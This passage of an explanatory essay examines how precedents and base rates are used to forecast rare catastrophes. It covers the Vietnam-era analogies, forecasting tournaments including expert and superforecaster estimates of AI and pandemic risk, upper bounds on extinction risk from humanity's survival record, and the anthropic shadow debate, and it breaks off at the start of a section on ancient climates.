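In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examines the 1965 decision to send large numbers of American troops to Vietnam. Using records of private discussions, Khong found that officials relied above all on the Korean War of 1950–53. In Korea the United States had stopped a communist North from conquering a non-communist South, which suggested that intervention could work again. China had entered that war when American forces advanced toward its border, which suggested avoiding an invasion of North Vietnam. Khong argues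 that this explains why President Lyndon Johnson intervened, and why he did so gradually. Because the precedent fits the particular option chosen and officials used it in private, Khong rejects the sceptics' view that leaders use analogies only to justify decisions they have already made.

Under Secretary of State George Ball had told colleagues in 1964 that South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea the United States had acted under a United Nations mandate, in support of a fairly stable government, against an army that openly crossed a border. In Vietnam it faced a long insurgency and a government that kept changing. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was the better guide. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, answered with a memorandum listing how the American position differed from the French one. Officials looked for differences from the precedent they disliked,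 but kept using the Korean one despite the differences Ball had listed. Khong explains this with findings from psychology that people choose analogies by surface resemblance and ease of recall, and then interpret new information to fit them.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt advised officials to separate what is known from what is unclear and what is presumed, and to write down the similarities and differences before relying on any precedent. They drew partly on the 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against a swine flu that officials feared would repeat the 1918 pandemic. A written list of similarities and differences would have included Ball's objections, but officials would still have had to judge how much weight to give them.

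### Testing analogies on real conflicts

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether a more disciplined use of analogies gives better forecasts. They used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a corporate takeover and an argument between neighbouring countries over river water. Experts read disguised descriptions of the conflicts and predicted which of several possible decisions the parties had made.

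Some experts used their judgement without any special method. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers, so the experts could not adjust it to suit their intuition. The officials Khong studied did nearly the reverse, starting with one precedent and defending it.

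The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than the roughly 28% expected from guessing. Structured analogies raised accuracy to 46%. Among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy reached 60%. Discussing the conflicts with other people did not improve accuracy.

The 60% figure may overstate how much the method helps. Experts were not randomly assigned to have several analogies and relevant experience, so those who had them may have understood the conflicts better in other ways. The sample of eight conflicts is also small. The improvement from 32% to 46% is a fairer measure of the method, though more than half of the forecasts were still wrong.

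In a companion study of the same conflicts, Green and Armstrong asked novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each decision. These forecasts were no better than picking the most likely outcome, which suggests that the benefit comes from recalling actual cases and that stating forecasts as frequencies is not enough. Experts were also no more accurate when they were confident. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of their 35 low-confidence forecasts, though with so few forecasts the difference could be due to chance. In Green's earlier work, having volunteers act out the conflict, which uses no precedents, had reduced error by 47%.

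### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test of expert judgement, starting in the 1980s. He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for tens of thousands of forecasts, such as whether a government would fall or a currency would weaken. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the experts' forecasts were on average only slightly better than chance and worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. Experts who drew on many sources and revised their views did better than those who explained everything with one big idea, but they still did not beat the best formulas.

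Tetlock and colleagues later entered a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency and found that a few volunteers consistently forecast much better than the rest. They called the top 2% superforecasters. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes, these people stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so luck cannot explain their results. Many of them begin with a base rate. For example, to judge whether a particular American family owns a pet, they first look up the share of American households with pets, then consider what they know about the family. In controlled trials within the tournament, less than an hour of training, which included advice on finding comparison classes, improved accuracy by roughly 6 to 11%.

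Most of the questions in that tournament resolved within about a year and concerned elections, conflicts and prices, for which similar events were easy to find. The tournament's results are good evidence for using base rates on such questions, but extinction by 2100 is much further off, and similar events are harder to find.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists to forecast threats to humanity. The participants wrote out their reasoning, discussed it in teams, and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*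 (2023), the specialists' median forecasts for 2100 were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%.

It is easiest to see how much of this gap came from counting different past cases for pandemics, because Williams, writing with the institute, summarised the teams' reasoning. Forecasters disagreed about how far back to look and whether to trust old death counts. Their base rates for a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, which would mean a chance of about 7% to 32% by 2100 if nothing changed. The teams most often mentioned 0.3–0.35% a year, or 20–24% by 2100. Most forecasters then went lower because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and surveillance had reduced the danger.

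For biological weapons, forecasters could count only confirmed attacks that killed enough people, or also include attempts and suspected attacks. Most counted only the confirmed attacks, which gave a count of zero for nearly every question. The usual exception was the question about an attack by a state killing at least 1,000 people, because Japan had used such weapons against China during the Second World War.

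Specialists and superforecasters gave fairly similar answers about these routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and attacks, but they diverged on extinction, which has no past cases. The seven biological specialists who answered the final survey put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at about 1%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.012%, about 80 times lower. Seven people are a tiny sample, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Still, a dispute over base rates should have shown up most clearly on the questions with past cases to count, and on those the two groups gave similar answers.

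The starting cases mattered more for AI, where the two groups were furthest apart. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments. By the end, the median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, barely closer than at the start. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had arrived and driven others to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The groups had chosen different sets of past cases, and there was no shared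 record they could use to settle which set was right.

The disagreement was also partly about timing. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or well-being, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the worried group put it at 40%.

Participants' estimates also seem to reflect something more general than base rates, since those who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons too, although the past cases for these risks have little in common. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that pessimists are more likely to become specialists in catastrophe, and that their work rarely corrects their pessimism. Forecasting tournaments may in turn select people who expect little to change, because most dramatic events do not happen within the period a short question covers,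 though the paper finds no such reason for optimists to do well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the lack of movement in forecasts makes sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the prospect of being proved wrong is remote.

### Checking the forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved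 accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

Forecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and too little in AI. They predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

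The correlation between forecasters' overall short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk was close to zero for every risk, so the most accurate forecasters were about as likely to be alarmed as the least accurate. These results give little support to the idea that people who were right about AI progress deserve more trust about AI risk.

A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), shows how far forecasters revise their views as evidence arrives. In April and May 2026, a separate panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, nine months after first answering the same question. On the ten-point scale they used, credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the superforecasters, who had been more cautious,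 moved further and ended up close to the experts. Even so, nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. The survey also asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were about three and a half hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

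### From frequent events to unprecedented ones

Forecasters learn from being wrong, but they have almost no opportunity to do so with catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

When disasters are rare, it can take many results to show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose Ann gives each of many unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance of happening, and Ben gives each a 3% chance. Each time a disaster doesn't happen, the result favours Ann by a ratio of only 1.03, because she gave that outcome a probability of 0.999 and Ben gave it 0.97. It would take about 78 such results in a row to favour Ann by ten to one, whereas a single disaster would favour Ben by thirty to one. After only a few results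 without a disaster, their records would look almost equally good, even though Ben thinks the danger is thirty times greater. A forecast of whether humanity survives until 2100 has only one result, and nobody would be left to score it if humanity died out.

Forecasters may also earn a good record on ordinary questions by always expecting things to stay the same, a habit that would make them miss an unprecedented disaster. The no-change formula did well in the tournament partly because many questions concerned quantities that move slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. Expecting continuity is still a good starting point, since most predicted breaks from the pattern never come, but a high score earned that way is very weak evidence of how well a forecaster would recognise a real break.

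People also struggle to express very small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a survey in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower numbers after seeing examples of unlikely events. Superforecasters are probably less susceptible because they use probabilities constantly, but tournaments on elections and prices seldom test whether forecasters can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

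One response is to forecast the earlier steps on the way to a disaster. Williams suggests asking how many animal infections will spill over into people, or what share of companies that sell synthetic DNA will screen their customers. Events like these happen often enough to have base rates, and forecasters would find out within a few years whether they were right. It is harder to find steps that also bear strongly on the final outcome. In the eight-week study of AI, one of the best questions the participants devised for 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

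## How much does a long record of survival prove?

Forecasters can't build a track record on human extinction, but humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used that record to estimate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other known hazards could miss some dangers. The survival record also covers dangers nobody has discovered yet, because our ancestors survived every natural danger of their time.

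### From survival to an upper bound

The calculation applies the formula for a quiet century, e^(−μ*t*), to a much longer record, with μ now the hazard rate for extinction. At a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, surviving 200,000 years is almost certain, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took that rate as their baseline. They then asked how high μ would have to be to make our survival only a tenth as probable as that. Rounding the baseline probability to 1,

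e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, so μ = ln 10 / 200,000 = 0.0000115,

which is about 1 in 87,000 a year. To make our survival only a millionth as probable, μ would have to be about 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century, these rates come to a risk of about 0.1% and 0.7%.

Both figures are upper bounds, and the record would look the same if the true rate were a thousand times lower. The probability we give a rate depends on what we believed beforehand as well as on its relative likelihood, so a relative likelihood of 0.1 is not the same as a 10% probability. Someone who began by thinking 1 in 87,000 and a negligible rate equally likely would end up giving the higher rate a probability of 9%, while someone who began 90% sure of the higher rate would still give it 47%. Prior beliefs matter much less for the stricter bound. Even someone who began 99% sure of a rate of 1 in 14,000 would end up giving it a probability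 of only about 1 in 10,000.

Doubling the length of the record halves the bound, so it matters when we start counting. The table applies both standards to several starting points, with the years since the first nuclear weapons in the last row.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that makes survival a tenth as likely | Yearly rate that makes survival a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
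| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Early *Homo sapiens* fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear weapons (1945) | 81 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |

The figure for the whole genus is the most reassuring, but we usually want to know the risk to our own species. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years while the genus survived.

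All these figures assume a constant hazard rate, which studies of fossil species suggest is a good approximation. If the rate has varied, the bound applies to its average over the whole period, so the risk could have been well above the bound for a few thousand years.

### Other species as a check

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bound with how often other species have gone extinct. Those extinctions would not have prevented people from being here to count them. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for a single species. Species in the human family lasted a median of 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions are much rarer. Even by a generous count, there were only 18 in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million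 years.

All of these rates are below the ceiling of 1 in 87,000. This only mildly confirms the ceiling, because most plausible rates would fall below one that high. The comparison is more useful as a hint that the true rate is probably closer to one in a million than to 1 in 87,000, if we resemble our relatives.

One natural hazard occurs more often than the ceiling rate. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. If that is right, most of them could not have killed everyone. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. If humans had survived only by a fluke, we would expect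 more damage to other species.

### The 81 years since 1945

For nuclear war, only the years since 1945 count. Those 81 years without a nuclear exchange give an upper bound of ln 10 / 81, or about 1 in 35 a year, which is about 2,500 times higher than the bound on natural extinction. A constant hazard of 1 in 35 a year would mean a 94% chance of nuclear war within a century, and we cannot rule out even that from the record by the standard we used for natural risks.

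The same ceiling applies to extinction from any danger that began in 1945. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how far such a danger could exceed the natural ones with President John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, even the lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the strictest ceiling on natural risk.

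Kennedy's odds were one participant's guess, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. But the calculation shows why humanity's survival for 200,000 years doesn't show that the risk from nuclear weapons is low. Surviving 81 years with these weapons is compatible with a negligible risk and with one of a few percent a year, so narrowing the range requires other evidence.

### Counting near misses

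Near misses are one source of such evidence. They happen more often than the disaster itself, and they let us split the hazard into how often dangerous crises arise and how likely each is to end in war.

Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, supposes that the Cuban missile crisis had a 25% chance of escalating and that each year has a 4% chance of an equally severe crisis, which together give a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war. At that risk, the chance of going 62 years without a nuclear war is about 54%. How much those 62 years should lower the estimate depends on how sure we were of it beforehand. In Dynomight's example, someone who thought the risk could be anywhere from 0% to about 5% should lower their average estimate from 1% to 0.64%, while someone almost certain of 1% should lower it only to 0.99%. Dynomight thinks nobody could understand international politics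 well enough to be that certain, which seems right.

Finding more near misses doesn't always raise the estimated risk. Suppose historians find that there were ten crises as severe as the Cuban missile crisis, not one. Crises are then more common than we thought, but all ten ended peacefully. The chance of that was less than 6% if each crisis had a 25% chance of escalating to war, and 82% if each had a 2% chance. So the discovery should also lower our estimate of each crisis's chance of escalating. One crisis in 81 years with a 25% chance of war gives a yearly risk of 0.31%, and ten with a 2% chance each give almost the same risk, 0.25%.

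This calculation treats the crises as interchangeable, but real crises differ. A crisis is reassuring if it ended because both leaders wanted a way out, but not if it ended because a single officer happened to disobey a procedure, since the next officer may follow it. The details of near misses are often more informative than their number because they show which safeguards worked and whether those safeguards still exist.

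### Natural dangers in modern conditions

Some risks are partly natural and partly modern. A new disease may come from an animal, as diseases always have, and then spread by air travel. An asteroid too small to threaten humanity could start a nuclear war if a government mistook it for an attack. The survival bound does not cover such cases directly, but it can show how much modern conditions would have to contribute.

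Suppose someone claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. By the strictest standard, the past rate cannot plausibly have been above 1 in 14,000, so for the claim to be true, modern conditions must have raised the risk at least 14-fold. The tighter bound from the genus *Homo* would require an 870-fold increase. Both figures are minimums, because the bounds cover all natural causes of extinction, not just disease.

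A 14-fold increase may be believable, since people now live in large cities and cross oceans in hours. An 870-fold increase needs a much stronger argument, and medicine has tended to lower the risk. The calculation replaces a vague worry about modern life with a specific number that someone has to defend, though it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. It also covers only extinction. Epidemics that kill millions are far more common, and their history is separate evidence.

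### Does being here to look distort the record?

These calculations treat our survival as evidence that the risk was low. But any species that asks how long it has survived must have survived so far, however dangerous its past was. Several researchers have argued that this observation selection effect makes survival records much less informative than they look.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, considered events that would sterilise whole regions of space, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. They argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gives a false sense of security about how rare such events are, because observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped. They wrote that our survival is consistent with the typical cosmic neighbourhood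 being sterilised every 10,000 years and ours having been extremely lucky.

The Earth's long survival is weak evidence that sterilising catastrophes are rare, because we could not be here to observe anything else. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before disaster had much time to strike. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

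In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They used "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe because they contain no survivors, and argued that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have left no survivors.

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. If 100 planets go through one period, fifty have no catastrophe, and people survive on only five of the other fifty. Of the 55 planets that still have people, five have a catastrophe in their past. Survivors therefore see a frequency of 9%, while the true chance is 5.5 times higher. The gap grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. If it always kills everyone, survivors see a frequency of zero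 whatever the true rate is, so the researchers concluded that we should have "no confidence" in estimates of such events based on history.

### How long do observers take to appear?

The bound on natural extinction looks like the kind of estimate they warned against. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how much this objection could weaken the bound. They assumed that early humans had to take some further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before they could study their own past. They then considered only histories in which humans took that step, and asked how strongly a 200,000-year record would still count against a high extinction rate.

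The answer depends on how the step happens, so the paper considers four models. In the first, the step is a single lucky event with the same chance of happening every year, like a rare mutation. In the second, it is a single event that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows. In the third, it requires several events in sequence. In the fourth, it takes a fixed amount of time, with no randomness.

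Selection hardly matters in the single-event model with a constant chance. Even if becoming an observer typically took billions of years, the 1 in 87,000 bound would weaken only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000. Observers can have short histories even when this step is slow. Suppose that species like ours typically die out within 1,000 years and that the step takes a million years on average. Nearly all of the few species that become observers will do so early, after about 1,000 years, because hardly any last much longer, so their records will be short. A species with a 200,000-year record can therefore still conclude that its extinction rate is probably low.

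The reasoning fails if observers cannot appear early. If they always take 200,000 years to appear, every observer will have a record at least that long, whether the extinction rate is high or low, so the record is no evidence about the rate. Models in which the chance of observers appearing rises over time, or in which several events must happen first, approach this result only with extreme settings. For the strictest bound to fail, for example, observers would have to require about 16 steps in sequence, or their chance of appearing would have to rise so steeply that it is less than one in a trillion within 10,000 years.

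Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed-time model implausible. If the extinction rate is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (the paper prints 1 in 200 million). Anyone who thinks we were that lucky should also consider the chance that a species develops science unusually fast. At this extinction rate, a species has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If its chance of developing science by then is better than about 1 in 180 million, observers with short records will outnumber those with long ones. We would need a lot of confidence to say that the chance is lower than that.

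They also point out that the timing of modern behaviour varied widely. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is decent evidence against a fixed timetable, but weaker evidence that anyone could have developed science within 10,000 years, because painting and fossil dating are very different achievements.

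### Volcanoes, Martians and a barking dog

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. On this view, our beliefs should follow the evidence we have, whether or not we could have observed anything else.

Survivorship bias is real in other settings, so Thomas has to explain why it is absent here. Suppose David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. The ten people could be the same in both cases, but the strength of the evidence depends on how he selected them. We therefore need to know which case our own history resembles.

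Thomas works this out by comparing three imaginary cases:

- **Supervolcano.** One person lives in each generation on Earth. Before each generation there is an unknown chance of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack, who lives after many generations, finds in the rocks how often eruptions have happened. None was fatal. Should he think that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency he sees?
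- **The Martians.** Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger, and studies the same record of eruptions on Earth. She would have been alive to discover a fatal one.
- **Barking Dog.** Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how biased it is. Each time it lands heads, there is a known chance that his dog barks, but the dog never does. Heads are like eruptions, and a bark is like a fatal eruption.

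Jacob can ignore the dog's silence. Suppose that 20 tosses give four heads and that the dog has a 90% chance of barking at each head. The chance that it stays silent is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Once we know there were four heads, that chance is the same whether the coin is fair or heavily biased. The silence is therefore no further evidence about the coin, and Jacob should estimate the chance of heads at about 20%.

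Jill's case differs from Jacob's because a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people ever live. Thomas thinks this should make no difference. When we estimate a coin's bias, we do not usually need a theory about how the result will affect the world's population.

Jack's case differs from Jill's because a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing. But Jack and Jill can share nearly all their evidence. They both know the history of eruptions, that Jack and Jill exist, and that they are each one of the two. The main thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Given everything else he knows, the eruption rate doesn't affect how likely he is to be Jack. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill, who should reason like Jacob, and all three can trust the frequency they observe.

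### Two effects that cancel

This conclusion seems to conflict with the calculation in which survivors see one catastrophe for every 5.5 they should expect. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but says it leaves out half the evidence. Survival itself suggests that catastrophes are rare, while the observed frequency, given survival, suggests that they are more common than they look, and the two effects cancel.

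For example, suppose Jack's record covers eleven generations with one eruption, that people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and that the chance of an eruption before each generation is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving eleven generations is about 281 times more probable at the lower rate. Given that people survived, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more probable at the higher rate, because where eruptions are frequent, the survivors are mostly those who had few of them. The argument for the shadow includes only this second factor. Including both means dividing 281 by 3.9, which gives odds of 72 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. One head in eleven coin tosses gives exactly the same odds in favour of a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin.

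The same omission affects the four models of how observers appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became observers and asked what the long record added. But if becoming an observer takes 200,000 years, our having become observers is already strong evidence of a low extinction rate. Thomas includes this evidence by multiplying e^(−μ*t*) by the chance that observers have appeared by time *t* if humanity lasts that long. That chance is the same for every extinction rate, so it does not affect the comparison between rates, and the original bounds still hold, even in the fixed-time model.

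Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was also unnecessary, and it weakened their result. At 95% confidence, their method shows that sterilising events come at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Using the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang without the correction raises that minimum to 4.5 billion years.

A simulated game suggests that survivors can judge a risk well by ordinary Bayesian updating, even though they have seen only safe outcomes. Will Howard proposed the game as an objection, in reply to a forum post by Rose (2024) that shared Thomas's paper. A player repeatedly draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Survivors then choose between another draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Howard argued that survivors would underestimate the danger and keep drawing, because every survivor has seen only safe balls. After simulating the game, Howard found that Bayesian updating gave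 the best strategy and withdrew the objection. Most players who survive many draws do have safe jars, and Bayes' rule already takes account of those who don't.

### What the argument assumes about observers

The step from Jacob to Jill is the most debatable. Thomas relies on the principle that if we know a coin's chance of landing heads, our confidence in heads should equal that chance. This principle causes trouble when the result of the toss affects how many people exist, even though it sounds too obvious to dispute.

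Suppose Jacob has forgotten who he is and knows only that he is one of the people in the world. His chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 if there are ten people and 1 in 100 if there are a hundred, so learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller population by ten to one. If a coin toss determines the population and heads makes it smaller, Jacob's confidence in heads can match the known chance before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both. Thomas chooses afterwards, since nobody is ever really in the earlier position, and thinks ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such a bizarre case.

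Other philosophers have proposed rules for reasoning about the bizarre case. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers in our world. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also treat worlds with more observers as more likely to be ours. The two rules lead to different conclusions on many questions, so it matters whether the anthropic shadow appears under either of them.

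In a comment on Rose's post, Trammell applied both rules to a world that lasts at most two years, with one observer each year. The chance of extinction after the first year is either 50% or 10%, and we initially consider these equally likely. If we find ourselves in the second year, both rules lower the probability of the more dangerous world from 50% to 36%. We would get the same figure if the risk were rain instead of extinction and the first year had been dry. A full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50%.

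If the world might last a third year, self-sampling gives 40%, while self-indication still gives 36%. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found a similar gap with two planets that can each last two years, where self-sampling gives 38.5%. Trammell attributes these differences to the doomsday argument, a separate and much disputed idea. According to this argument, most people would live later than we do if humanity had a long future, so our early position is evidence that the future will be short. The effect is small here, and survival is still evidence of safety under both rules.

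Crisford (2022) had already found, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, that the full shadow needs two assumptions. First, there must be so many inhabited planets that someone is bound to survive this long whatever the risk. Second, we must compare ourselves only with observers at our own stage of history. If we also count observers from earlier stages, survival becomes informative again, because more of those who reach our stage live in safe worlds. The large number of planets is plausible, but the restriction to one stage is much harder to defend, and it isn't clear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens.

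### Defences of the shadow

A simpler defence is that our own existence can never be evidence, since we could not have observed anything else. Crisford tests this with Russian roulette. You pick at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If surviving is no evidence of which gun you hold, you should not mind switching guns for a second round. But a player who always switches has to survive both guns, and so has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through two rounds, while a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance.

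Jonas Moss had defended the idea in the comments, arguing that we have to condition on being alive because we can never find ourselves in a situation where we don't exist. After discussing the guns with Crisford, Moss agreed that this approach was incoherent for decisions, because it treats survival as certain when learning about the risk but not when choosing what to do next, and later withdrew the original argument. Dynomight reaches a similar view by imagining that the revolver is pointed at the ground and players go home if it fires. The probabilities are the same as if they had died, so death cannot be what makes the evidence special. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise argues that this kind of selection can affect any set of things, whether or not they are observers.

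Alexey Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) makes the most detailed case for the shadow. It came out before Thomas's paper, so it answers only earlier objections. In one example, 10,000 planets are dangerous, each with a 1% chance of producing a civilisation before catastrophe strikes, and ten are perfectly safe. About 100 dangerous planets and all ten safe ones produce civilisations, so an observer is probably on a dangerous planet that got lucky.

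The conclusion follows from the numbers, but survival still counts as evidence. It reduces the odds that a planet is dangerous from 1,000:1 to 10:1, a factor of 100, just as Thomas says it should. The pessimism comes from assuming that dangerous planets are far more common to begin with. That could be true, and if we had good evidence for it we should be more worried than our own record suggests, but Turchin concedes that there are no data on the proportions.

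Turchin also rejects the idea that observers could have appeared early. He argues that we should compare ourselves only with people who can understand the anthropic shadow, who have existed for only about 50 years. His argument would weaken the reply based on the four models, which assumes that early observers are possible, but it does not affect Thomas's reply, which works even if observers always take 200,000 years to appear.

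Turchin makes an exception for nuclear war, since people have been discussing such arguments for most of the nuclear age. If nuclear wars typically came every ten years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves more than 75 years into that age without one. The shadow should be weak here anyway, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it. The main weakness of the 81-year record is that it is short.

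The debate has continued since Thomas's paper, though mostly about related questions. akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, still relied on the anthropic shadow, and a commenter objected that this was belief in magic under a new name. The EA Forum's page *Anthropic shadow* lists no formal reply to Thomas. Philosophers and scientists who study how common life is must also decide whether to count their own existence as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that we could never observe a lifeless world, but argues that this does not explain why life exists. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that we condition on the existence of the particular observer doing the reasoning, and on how that observer was selected from all those whose data someone could have analysed.

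The number of planets also matters in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024). In its model, an outsider who examines one planet and finds life there should raise their estimate of how easily life arises. Under one of the rules the paper considers, however, someone who lives on one of very many planets learns nothing about this from finding life at home. This supports Crisford's point that a large universe can make our existence less informative. But the model leaves out how long life takes to develop and how long it lasts, so it does not include the restriction to a single stage of history that the full shadow requires.

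Turchin worries that the shadow may hide how fragile our surroundings are. Some natural disaster might be long overdue, like an overinflated balloon that has not burst yet, and a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, our long survival makes an overdue disaster less likely than Turchin suggests. But the survival record covers only what happened without human interference, so even if there were no shadow, we could not use it to work out how much interference our surroundings can withstand.

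## What can ancient climates tell us about the warming ahead?

Carbon dioxide levels and temperatures have both changed many times, and geologists can estimate by how much, so researchers who study ancient climates have more to work with than a record of survival. Climate scientists use these changes to work out climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. They apply this one physical quantity to the present and try to correct it for differences between the old climate and ours. This method does not assume that the future will repeat any past period.

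### From a past temperature to climate sensitivity

The Earth's temperature is steady when the planet loses as much energy to space as it absorbs from the sun. A forcing is a change that upsets this balance, and scientists measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Extra carbon dioxide is a forcing because it traps heat. The loss of an ice sheet is another, because bare ground reflects less sunlight than ice. A warmer planet radiates more heat, which helps to restore the balance, but warming also adds water vapour to the air and melts sea ice, and both of these changes cause more warming. The feedback, λ, is the combined effect of all these responses on the energy balance for each degree of warming. The whole relationship is

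ΔN = ΔF + λΔT,

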